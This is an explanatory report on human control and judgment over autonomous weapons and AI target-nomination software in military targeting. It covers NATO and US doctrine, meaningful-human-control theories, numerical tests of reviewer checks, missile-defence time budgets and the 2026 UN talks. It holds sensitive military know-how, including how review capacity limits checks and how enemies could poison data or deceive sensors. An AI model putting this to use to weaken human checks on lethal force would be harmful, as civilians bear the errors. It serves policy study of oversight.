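# Human control and human judgment in targeting with autonomous and AI systems

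## How targets are chosen and where people take part

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what or whom to attack, match a weapon to the target, carry out the attack and assess the result. Staff do most of this work. Intelligence analysts, lawyers, weapons specialists and a commander can all be involved in a single air strike before a pilot is told about it, and many of these people now use software that sorts sensor data, proposes targets or ranks them. Some weapons find and attack a target on their own once someone has switched them on.

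Armed forces that use autonomous and AI systems say that people remain in control. This claim conflates control with judgment. Control is the power to set, limit, change or stop what a machine does. Judgment is reaching a reasoned view on whether a particular attack should go ahead. A person can have a lot of control but exercise little judgment, for instance if they can cancel an attack but lack the information to decide whether they should. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) discusses this issue following reports of AI use surrounding the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 157 people in February 2026.

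### The law that every attack has to satisfy

The law of war, which lawyers also call international humanitarian law, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects. A crew may bomb a rocket store but not the school across the road.
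- Proportionality: the civilian harm that attackers expect must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. A commander who expects to kill forty residents of a block of flats in order to destroy one parked lorry must not order the strike.
- Precautions in attack: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If an air force can hit an arms factory just as well at night, when the workers are at home, it should wait for night.

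"Excessive" has no numerical threshold, and "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. In 2024, Zhou, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argued that nobody can turn such evaluations into formulas, and that software may therefore inform human legal judgment but must not replace it.

NATO allies disagree about what to do when they are unsure whether an object is a military target. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) contains a presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation stating that it recognises no such legal presumption, on the ground that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. The disagreement matters for software because a program that matches data against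 a profile typically yields a probability, and someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

### One target, from sensor to strike

NATO doctrine has a six-phase cycle for dealing with a possible target, such as a warehouse on the edge of a town where an army suspects rockets are stored. The American manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has a very similar cycle.

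Politicians and commanders limit the choice of targets before anyone looks at the warehouse. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, approves broad sets of targets, and the commander of the joint task force sets the objectives that any strike has to serve. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the use of software at this level as still more an aspiration than a fact, although wargames run with AI may shape the objectives indirectly.

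The next step is collection. Targeting staff recommend what to look for, and drones, satellites and listening posts collect the intelligence. They collect more than analysts can review, so software filters it first. This filtering already affects the outcome, because analysts seldom ask about footage that was left out.

At the detection stage, an image-recognition program might flag lorries that unload long crates at the warehouse after dark. To find human targets, software can look for people whose daily movements resemble those of suspected fighters. An analyst decides whether to open a file on whatever the software flags.

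Then somebody has to establish what the building is. NATO calls this positive identification, asks for "reasonable certainty" that the building is a valid military objective, and divides the task into function and location. Machines can help far more with location, which can be measured, than with function, which people have to infer from signs such as crates, guards and lorries. A farm machinery dealer might produce several of the same signs. Software can correlate them, and intelligence staff check the accuracy of the material behind the file, a step the doctrine calls quality control.

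Once the file is good enough, a member state or a component command (such as the air or land headquarters) nominates the warehouse for a list of candidate targets. Software can now generate and rank such lists itself. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine reported Israeli practice since October 2023 and argue that these programs are now part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They reject the common description of the programs as mere aids.

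The legal review takes place at a validation board. The task force commander chairs the board or delegates that role, and operations, intelligence and legal staff support it. Its members ask whether the warehouse serves the commander's objectives, whether attacking it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. The lawyers advise the commander, who remains responsible. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the board attaches conditions, such as no daytime strikes. Protected places such as hospitals belong on a separate no-strike list.

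Weapons specialists then pick a munition, and certified analysts estimate the collateral damage, meaning the deaths and destruction the strike might inadvertently cause. Analysts have long used computer models of blast effects, but newer tools go further. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war. Zhou and Greipl suggest that software could also help protect civilians at this stage, by gathering online information about where they are or recommending the means of attack that would harm the fewest. NATO treats the damage estimate as an aid to the commander's judgment on proportionality, not a substitute for it.

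The commander approves a prioritised target list, which amounts to a formal order to attack. The commander can delegate this authority to subordinates where the operation plan permits, but must refer sensitive targets to the alliance's strategic level or to national governments. Software can compare courses of action and show which aircraft or missiles are available. Platforms such as the Maven Smart System, which NATO bought in 2025, combine several of these functions on one screen.

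In the attack, the component command issues the orders and a crew carries them out. The crew has its own duty to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the warehouse is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Software can help track a moving target. An Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile-phone location data to alert operators when a person already marked as a target reaches a given place. The attack is also the only stage at which an autonomous weapon operates.

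Damage assessment is the last step in the cycle. Intelligence staff judge what the strike destroyed and whether the site can still function, analysts record the actual civilian harm, and the staff recommend either attacking the warehouse again or removing it from the target list. Software can estimate damage from images. If it classifies a gutted building as intact and nobody notices the error, a second strike may hit the rubble and anyone who has come to dig through it.

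In real operations, the phases overlap and run backwards, and a target that turns up unexpectedly goes through a shortened version, usually within the current day's operations. The doctrine does not cover close combat. Even when the phases run in order, there is no single moment of decision. The commander who approves the strike relies on an identification that other people made from filtered data. Zhou and Greipl warn that one faulty output can cascade when several systems build on each other.

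### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some classifications include the landmine, an old and simple example that selects targets with a pressure plate and no AI. A decision-support system is software that gives people analyses, target nominations or plans, which they may accept or reject. One example is Habsora ("the Gospel"), which reportedly recommends targets to Israeli forces from pooled intelligence, while a person formally authorises each strike.

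Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems and find that they differ mainly in the kind of decision left to the human. The user of an autonomous weapon makes a general decision in advance, setting the type of target, the area and the hours, and the weapon turns that into a particular attack. The user may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explained in November 2026. The user of a decision-support system makes the particular decision, but bases it on a picture of the battlefield that software has put together.

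Mistakes therefore cause harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian lorry as a rocket launcher, it will hit the lorry unless something prevents it. The same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. This may be safer, provided that the person has some chance of noticing the error. The remedies for autonomous weapons are mostly limits that people set beforehand on target type, area and duration, along with a means of switching the weapon off. For decision support, the remedy is to ensure that users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

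The legal concern also differs between autonomous weapons and decision support. A person who launches an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand whether the attack satisfies distinction and proportionality, and that assessment can become outdated, for example if a family drives into the area an hour later. With decision support, the person makes the assessment while seeing the system's output, and the danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

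Whether a system is labelled an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system also matters in diplomacy and law. States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A News reported that in November 2026 they extended the expert talks through 2028 without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. Decision-support systems had no forum of their own when Blanchard and Bruun wrote. The treaty duty to review new weapons for lawfulness plainly covers autonomous weapons, but it is unclear how far it extends to software that only advises.

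Some systems are close to the border of the definition above, such as a missile that searches for its own target within an area a person has chosen. It counts as an autonomous weapon because nobody approves the particular ship it strikes. Still, an officer chose the area, the time and the type of target, and how far those choices determine which ship is hit depends on what is in the area. If the area contains one warship and nothing else, the officer has effectively picked the target. If the same missile is sent into an area that includes a shipping lane, the missile selects the target, and compliance with the duty of distinction depends on whether its sensor can tell a frigate from a ferry.

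The American Patriot air-defence system can work as either a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on its mode. In manual mode, the system selects a target and an operator decides whether to engage it, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category can depend on configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements as much as on the machine. They also describe how a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice, without any change of mode, if the people who approve its nominations pass them all without scrutiny. That is harder to spot than a Patriot crew changing modes, because on paper a human still authorises every strike.

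### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often sort systems by where a person stands relative to the "loop", the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. When a person is in the loop, the machine cannot attack until that person approves the target, as with a Patriot battery in manual mode. When a person is on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it, as with a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode with a crew at the console. When the person is out of the loop, the machine attacks and nobody can intervene, as with a buried mine.

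These labels give the person's place in the sequence, but not what the person can see, how long they have, or whether they can realistically refuse. For example, an officer who must approve each strike is in the loop, but can check almost nothing if they have twenty seconds per strike and see a map pin marked "rocket store". Another officer who is only on the loop, watching an autonomous weapon with live video, ten minutes and a working abort switch, could well catch a mistake.

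A person can be in the loop for one decision but not for another. A commander who approves an attack on a warehouse is in the loop for that attack, but may have been out of it earlier, when software selected thirty buildings from several thousand for her staff to review. She can reject any of the thirty, but she cannot tell whether another building should have been listed instead of the warehouse, or why the warehouse was listed. Using a weapon without a person in the loop is not always reckless. When a weapon attacks warships in an otherwise empty stretch of ocean, its user's earlier assessment has a fair chance of remaining true.

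A more useful notion is the meaningful check, a human review that has a real chance of catching a wrong output and stopping its effect. It partly overlaps with what diplomats call "meaningful human control". The conditions proposed by Zhou and Greipl include enough time to engage with an output and a separate source of data to compare it with. They fear that without such conditions, the person who approves becomes a "human rubber stamp".

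This raises the questions of how much a person can check, given the machine's speed, the difficulty of explaining its outputs, and the number of parts interacting inside and around it, and whether working with the machine changes how the person judges. Supervision means watching a machine do a task within preset limits, with the power to intervene. In human-machine teaming, the person and machine each do part of a task and adjust to each other as they go. An officer who has spent a whole shift refining a target list with a program may know its weaknesses better than any supervisor could, or may come to see the targets only as the program presents them.

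## What makes a human check meaningful

Suppose a missile is flying towards a lorry that software has flagged as a rocket carrier. The launch officer has control, through a working abort switch, but cannot see the lorry and so cannot judge whether to use it. An analyst in another building is watching live video, sees children climbing down from the back of the lorry and judges that the strike should stop, but she has no control because her line to the launch officer is down. A month later an inspector reads the logs, works out what happened and changes the procedure. The inspector had neither control nor judgment in this attack but provided oversight, which means watching how machines and their users perform and correcting them before, during or long after an attack.

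Armed forces routinely give the job of examining a strike and the power to cancel it to different people, often for good reasons. A military lawyer who advises against a strike usually cannot cancel it. The split does little harm if the person who can cancel the strike learns what others have seen in time to act. A meaningful check can therefore come from a group as well as from one officer. Oversight after a strike may improve the next check, but it comes too late to stop that strike.

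### The main accounts of human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. The group started from two claims that it expected most people to accept. The first was that a machine must not apply force without any human control. The second was that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. The group's *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) lists the further requirements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability afterwards.

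Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, asked for somewhat less in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They wanted operators to make informed, conscious decisions, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful. They also wanted designers and testers to make the weapon controllable, and armies to train its users properly. They did not require a way to stop the weapon after launch, so ordinary weapons such as artillery shells, which cannot be recalled once fired, can still meet the standard.

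In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini based their account of meaningful control on three jobs for the person: to act as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong, to be someone others can hold accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. They doubted that one formula could suit every weapon, so they proposed a high level of control by default, with lighter control as an exception for cases such as shooting down incoming missiles.

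*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets out a theory of such control. It draws on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza held that people control an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. The 2018 paper adapts this idea into two conditions for machines.

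- Tracking: the whole system, including its people and procedures, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If an ambulance in the street is a reason to hold fire, the system should hold fire when one turns up.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

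Neither condition requires direct control by an operator. A weapon that nobody can interrupt could meet the tracking condition if it reliably spared ambulances. Even with an operator at the console, a weapon could fail that condition if the screen showed an ambulance and a troop carrier as the same green square.

The United States avoids the word "control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2018 that what is "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the setting. On this view, people must take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. An officer who sets a weapon's area and hours of operation may therefore have exercised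 enough judgment over strikes she will never see. The directive also requires testing, and senior review for some systems, but no one can tell from the phrase "appropriate levels" alone when there is too little human judgment.

AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported in June that the president had ordered an updated directive to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities. The 2023 edition was still in force then, and no replacement appears to have come out since. But the Pentagon has already revised its targeting manual. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision, which was approved in April but not published, describes an expected move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied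 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, depending on which decisions the Pentagon counts as critical.

### A working test

These accounts list the ingredients of a good check but do not show how the ingredients combine. A simple way to combine them is to follow one wrong output, such as a farm machinery depot that software has nominated as a rocket store, and ask what has to happen for a person to stop the strike. Somebody has to examine the nomination, recognise the error and act in time:

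P(stop) = P(examine) × P(recognise, if examined) × P(act in time, if recognised)

In a hypothetical case, an officer examines 90% of the wrong nominations, recognises half of the errors she examines, and stops half of the strikes she recognises as mistaken. Her chance of stopping any given error is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.23. Out of a hundred wrong nominations, 77 or 78 go through, even though she examines ninety of them and could truthfully report that she reviews nearly everything.

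Because the factors multiply, the weakest ones matter most. An order to examine every nomination would raise the share of errors stopped only from 23% to 25%. If better imagery raised recognition from 0.5 to 0.9, the share would be about 41%. A second officer with the same abilities, working independently, would bring it to about 40%. But if both officers look at the same misleading picture, the second will probably miss most of what the first missed, and the gain will be much smaller.

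Multiplying the average rates for each step can give the wrong total. Suppose that on quiet days the officer examines every error, recognises 80% of them and acts in time on 90% of those she recognises, so she stops 72%. On busy days she examines 80%, recognises 20% of those and acts in time on 10% of the ones she recognises, so she stops less than 2%. If both kinds of day have equal numbers of errors, the averages are again 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, which suggests that she stops 23% overall. The true share is 37%. Measuring recognition only on the errors she examined, and action only on those she recognised, gives the right total, but that total doesn't show that there is almost no check on busy days.

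The test also doesn't count good outputs that a person wrongly rejects. An officer who refuses every nomination stops every error and scores a perfect 1, so anyone using the test needs a second figure for mistaken refusals. The test gives a misidentified empty shed the same weight as a misidentified school. It covers only the outputs that reach a person, so it misses whatever the software filtered out earlier. Nobody knows the real numbers for a war because many errors are never discovered. An army could plant known errors in an exercise and count how many its staff catch, although people who suspect a test may read more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift.

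The test also has no pass mark, because how good a check has to be depends on how often the machine is wrong and what its errors destroy. If a thousand nominations contain one error, a check that catches 23% of errors leaves less than one mistaken strike on average, but if they contain a hundred, it leaves 77 or 78. The test mainly helps to find the step at which a check fails and to identify any check in which one of the factors is close to zero.

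### A landmine, a missile and a signature

A soldier who buries an anti-vehicle mine may have chosen the spot with care and good information, which is roughly what Horowitz and Scharre ask for. But that information goes out of date while the mine stays in the ground, and a school bus may set it off a year later. The mine clearly fails the tracking condition, because it responds to weight, which is a poor substitute for the reasons that make a vehicle a lawful target. It may still pass the tracing condition, since the officer who ordered the minefield knew what mines do. Once the mine is armed, nobody examines what sets it off, so the chance of stopping an error is zero unless someone has fenced the field or fitted a timer. Directive 3000.09 does not address this problem because it excludes mines from its scope.

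With a fire-and-forget missile, a pilot identifies a particular tank, locks the missile's seeker onto it, fires and turns away. Nobody can call the missile back after launch, so the chance of acting in time is again zero, and the pilot lacks the chance to intervene that Article 36 wants. Yet most people would say that the pilot made a proper decision, and that decision passes the test if the test is applied before launch, when the pilot could still hold fire if the vehicle turned out to be a tractor. A check can come before launch as long as little can change between the check and the impact. That is a fair assumption for a flight of twenty seconds but a poor one for a weapon that circles for six hours, so longer flights depend more on limits set before launch.

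The third case is an officer who approves a strike without reading the file. She has full authority to refuse, the file is complete and nobody is rushing her, but she signs because the last two hundred were fine. She has complete control but exercises no judgment, so her approval provides no check on the strike, however capable she is. Article 36 gives a similar example of a person pressing a fire button.

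She meets the standards of some of the other accounts, at least in part. She meets the tracing condition because she could have understood what she was signing. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, she does one of the person's three jobs, because a court can hold her accountable, but she is no use as a fail-safe. The American design rule is also met, because the system allowed her to use her judgment, even though she chose not to. (She does break the directive's separate requirement that those who authorise the use of such weapons do so with appropriate care.) A human check can therefore provide accountability and no prevention at all, so an army that wants both has to test for each.

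### Two objections to relying on a human

Many critics say that putting a human in the loop is no cure-all. Ben Green made this argument about civilian software in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, partly because of automation bias. He also thought the policies do harm, since a nominal reviewer makes it easier to adopt bad software and then takes the blame for its mistakes. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt the software.

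The objection is right about officers who sign without reading, and it probably applies to many who do read, but it does not show that no check can work. Green is in effect asking armies to measure whether their checks work, which they now assume, and they could start by planting errors in exercises. His argument does count against treating a person's presence as sufficient. If an army cannot raise a factor that is close to zero, adding a signature barely reduces errors, and the honest choices are to restrict the machine or do without it.

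A more radical proposal is to stop insisting on human control and certify the system instead, as aviation authorities certify an autopilot. Testers would run the weapon through many realistic cases, compare its errors with those of trained crews, and license it for the conditions in which it did at least as well. The idea has roots in Ronald Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which argued that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers because they do not panic or take revenge. If a machine hits the wrong target once in a thousand attacks and a crew does so ten times, anyone who insists on using the crew has to justify nine more mistaken attacks per thousand.

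One reply is that testing can't easily establish how reliable a weapon is. To be 95% confident that a weapon errs less than once in a thousand attacks, testers need about three thousand trials in a row without an error, and the trials have to resemble the war in which the army will use it. An enemy who learns what the sensor looks for will deliberately create conditions that differ from those in the trials. Each substantial software update also puts the earlier results in doubt.

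Another reply is that some legal duties have no agreed right answers to test a machine against. Lawyers looking at the same strike may disagree about whether the harm was excessive, so testers cannot count a machine's proportionality errors the way they count how often it mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher.

A moral reply is that a low error rate would not settle the matter. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), objects to leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm, and says in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology". She adds that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. Someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths will not accept her first point. The replies about evidence and proportionality do not depend on that point, and they are enough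 to rule out certification as a general substitute for human control. The case for certification is much better for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because the target is easy to describe and has nobody inside. Even there, a certificate can be combined with a human check, and Horowitz and Scharre already count testing as part of control.

### What states have agreed

Governments have argued over the same words in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report a week later, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed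 conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise them.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and set out measures that states should take to ensure it. A human in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations. Those responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, among other things by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning as it operates. Users must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must disable or destroy itself. States must also confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Elsewhere the draft asked for understandable interfaces, training and steps against automation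 bias.

Interfaces and training should help a person recognise errors, and a switch helps them act in time. But most of the measures are limits that people set in advance, and none requires anyone to examine each attack. The chair had himself asked whether people could exercise judgment and control indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Human Rights Watch (2025), which campaigns for "meaningful human control", called the UN phrase a "related concept".

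During the last session, the wording of the key paragraph, number 36, became "control and human judgment", which puts "human" before "judgment" only. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said afterwards that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of control. The states have therefore agreed that control and judgment are necessary, but some have reserved the right to decide what meets that requirement.

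Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the statement on control and judgment but reported that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the rest of the text. The final version dropped references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A reviewer needs predictability and explainability to recognise an error, so dropping them is a serious loss for meaningful human checks. The chair's summary suggests that some of this survives, since he mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use of such weapons and their anticipated effects.

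The report also characterises the weapons it covers, and the chair explained on the final day that this depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed to do. A weapon falls within the characterisation if it can be given a class of targets and decide which members to attack. This differs from a case where personnel have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. A missile that searches a stretch of sea for any warship of a given type therefore seems to be covered, while one that can only home in on the tank its crew has chosen does not. The text also doesn't cover software that nominates targets for a person to approve, even if that person approves them without reading.

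The report's legal force is still undecided. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, by Human Rights Watch's count. At the review conference in November, the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, as KPBS reported. States instead settled on a two-year extension and asked the expert group to produce an instrument. Some delegations refused to have the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop". The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and A News reports that a binding protocol remains an option.

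## Speed: when there is too little time to check

A reviewer who is short of time may skip some outputs, read the rest less carefully, and spot a mistake only after the weapon has been released. Haste can thus lower all three factors that decide whether a check stops a wrong strike. An armed force's options for addressing this depend on where the time pressure comes from.

### Imposed deadlines and chosen tempo

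When a missile is flying at a ship, the crew must respond before it arrives, or it will probably hit them. Their navy could have given them more time by keeping the ship further from the coast or fitting a better radar, but none of its policies can do so once the missile is in the air.

Commanders largely choose their force's tempo, the rate at which it finds, approves and attacks targets. If staff spend the morning checking a suspected rocket warehouse, it will usually still be there in the afternoon. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI helped leaders in the Iran war "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). That may be a good reason to choose a fast tempo, but it is not a deadline that the enemy has set.

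Some cases fall in between. A mobile rocket launcher may drive off in ten minutes, so an attacker who waits may lose the chance to strike it. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, waiting may also lead to deaths. Asking what would happen if everyone paused for ten minutes usually shows how much of the pressure is imposed. The ship would be hit, the launcher would escape or fire, and the warehouse would stay where it was.

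The distinction also matters for the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Very little is feasible in twenty seconds, but a force that could take all day to check a warehouse cannot easily justify spending only ninety seconds on it because of a schedule it set itself.

### A time budget for an incoming missile

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 km away, flying at 300 metres per second just above the waves. At much greater distances, the curve of the earth hides such a missile from a radar on a mast. The missile will reach the ship in 100 seconds. The crew want to destroy it at least 6 km away, to leave room for a second attempt and keep the debris off the ship. It will reach that distance in 80 seconds.

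The equipment needs some of this time. Assume that the radar takes 10 seconds to establish a steady track, the software 5 to classify it and the launcher 5 to fire. An interceptor flying at 600 metres per second then needs 10 seconds to cover the 6 km. That leaves 50 seconds for a person. In general:

time for a person = (R − r)/v − t − r/u

Here R is the distance at detection, r the distance at which the crew want to intercept, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's speed, and t the total time for detection, classification and launch.

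| Speed of the missile | 300 m/s | 600 m/s | 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds until it hits the ship | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Seconds until it is 6 km away | 80 | 40 | 27 |
| Detection, classification and launch | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Interceptor's flight | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left for a person | 50 | 10 | −3 |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts its flight time by two-thirds, but the equipment takes as long as before, so the person has no time left to decide. At 900 metres per second, even a fully automatic defence would intercept the missile at 4.8 km, missing the 6 km mark. Each second a person takes would bring the interception 360 metres closer, so ten seconds of thought would bring it to 1.2 km.

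Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* gives a similar example, with detection at 56 km and launch ten seconds later. An interceptor flying at the speed of sound meets an equally fast missile about 26 km out, but a missile three times as fast only about 11 km out. If a person deliberated for thirty more seconds, those distances would fall to about 21 km and 3.6 km.

Several missiles at once make the problem worse. An officer with 50 seconds to deal with five missiles has ten seconds for each, and Boord and Hoffman note that most defences cannot engage missiles from different directions at the same time. After a near miss in the Red Sea in January 2024, the naval analyst Jan van Tol said in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) that it remained to be seen how well crews would handle coordinated salvos.

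In that incident, a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can engage targets automatically, shot down the missile about 1.6 km from the destroyer. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h, so the missile was about five seconds from impact. The crew of another destroyer, the USS Carney, also had seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it, according to Task & Purpose.

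A crew can also have enough time to respond but fail to use it. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired an Exocet missile at the American frigate USS Stark from 22.5 nautical miles, about two minutes' flight. According to a timeline by the naval history site Station HYPO, a lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact. With a minute left, the officer in charge of the ship's defences put its Phalanx on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the warning to that officer, and the Exocet hit seconds later. The attack killed 37 sailors. An automatic defence might have saved them, and so might a crew that passed on what its lookout saw.

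Engineers have long responded to short deadlines by moving the human decision earlier. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne recommended that operators manage a ship's weapons through "preestablished doctrine" rather than try to react to each threat in real time. Whitely, writing for the same Johns Hopkins laboratory, described ships that rely on automated processes to select and fire their weapons. For instance, the crew might allow the system to fire at anything that approaches from the north at wave height and missile speed. Human judgment then goes into writing that rule and deciding when to switch it on.

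How well such a rule works depends on how well it fits the surroundings. Ousborne warned that dense commercial air traffic near coasts makes it hard to tell hostile contacts from neutral ones. Patriot batteries and the Aegis system on warships both operate under this kind of time pressure, and both have shot down aircraft that their crews should have spared.

### A review budget for nominated targets

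When software nominates targets, the number of reviewers usually limits how much time each check can get. If the software nominates n targets an hour and a proper review takes one person m minutes, the force needs n × m / 60 reviewers on duty. For example, it needs six reviewers if the software nominates twelve targets an hour and each review takes thirty minutes.

Suppose the software improves and n rises to 60. The force now needs thirty reviewers. If it still has six, each target gets six minutes of review, and if n rises to 240, each gets ninety seconds. The review that the written procedure describes can become impossible without anyone changing the procedure or deciding to weaken the check.

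The formula gives a minimum. Nominations come in bursts, and reviewers who are fully occupied in an ordinary hour never clear the backlog from a busy one. Reviewers also need sleep, so a post staffed around the clock takes at least three people. If an analyst and a lawyer must each spend thirty minutes on a file, m is sixty.

Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* (2026) cites Central Command's figures of 1,000 targets struck on the opening day of the Iran war and more than 13,000 by 9 April. Spending half an hour reviewing each of the opening-day targets within that day would take about 21 reviewers on duty at all times. Over the next forty days the average was about 300 targets a day, which would take six or seven. The United States can find that many trained people, and it may have reviewed many of the opening-day targets long before the war. The number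 of strikes therefore doesn't show that the reviews were hasty, but a force that claims to review each target properly should be able to say how many people did it and how long they took.

Extra reviewers don't help where one person has to make the decision. No commander can give serious thought to a thousand strikes in a day, so the commander has to delegate decisions to officers with less authority and often less experience.

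The force can also use the formula to set a limit on nominations. Six reviewers who need thirty minutes per target can handle twelve an hour, so their commander could cap nominations at that rate and let the rest wait. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch similarly asks states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within human cognitive capacities. It also calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until such safeguards exist.

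A cap is easiest to defend for buildings, because they don't move. The Minab school had once been part of the Iranian base next door, and American forces hit it through a targeting mistake, according to a New York Times account cited by Common Dreams. A reviewer with time to compare the target file with recent images might catch an error like that. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) uses the strike to illustrate the danger of acting quickly on faulty intelligence. But the Times account doesn't establish that haste or AI caused the mistake.

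### Does competition force everyone to machine speed?

Many officials would answer that a cap on tempo hands victory to a less careful enemy. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI makes the targeting cycle much faster.
2. The side with the faster cycle has a large military advantage.
3. Rivals will use AI in this way, with little human review.
4. Careful human review is slow enough to throw the advantage away.

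It follows that a force that wants to avoid defeat must cut its review until it runs at machine speed.

There is good evidence that AI speeds up parts of the cycle. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, for example, software proposed courses of action much faster than officers did. But aircraft still have to fly to the target. If a strike takes six hours from nomination to impact, cutting the review from thirty minutes to one shortens the process by only 8%. If the target is a launcher that will be gone in ten minutes, the strike is possible only with the shorter review.

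The second premise is clearly true of missile defence, as the time budget shows, and often true of targets that are about to move. It is much weaker for fixed targets. An air force that can carry out 300 strikes a day gains little from 3,000 nominated targets, unless the longer list contains better ones. Speed also creates military risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, points out in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that an enemy can poison the data or deceive the sensors on which an autonomous force relies. Faults do their damage sooner too. Hehir mentions a US Navy test in which operators lost control of a drone for three minutes and it capsized a tugboat.

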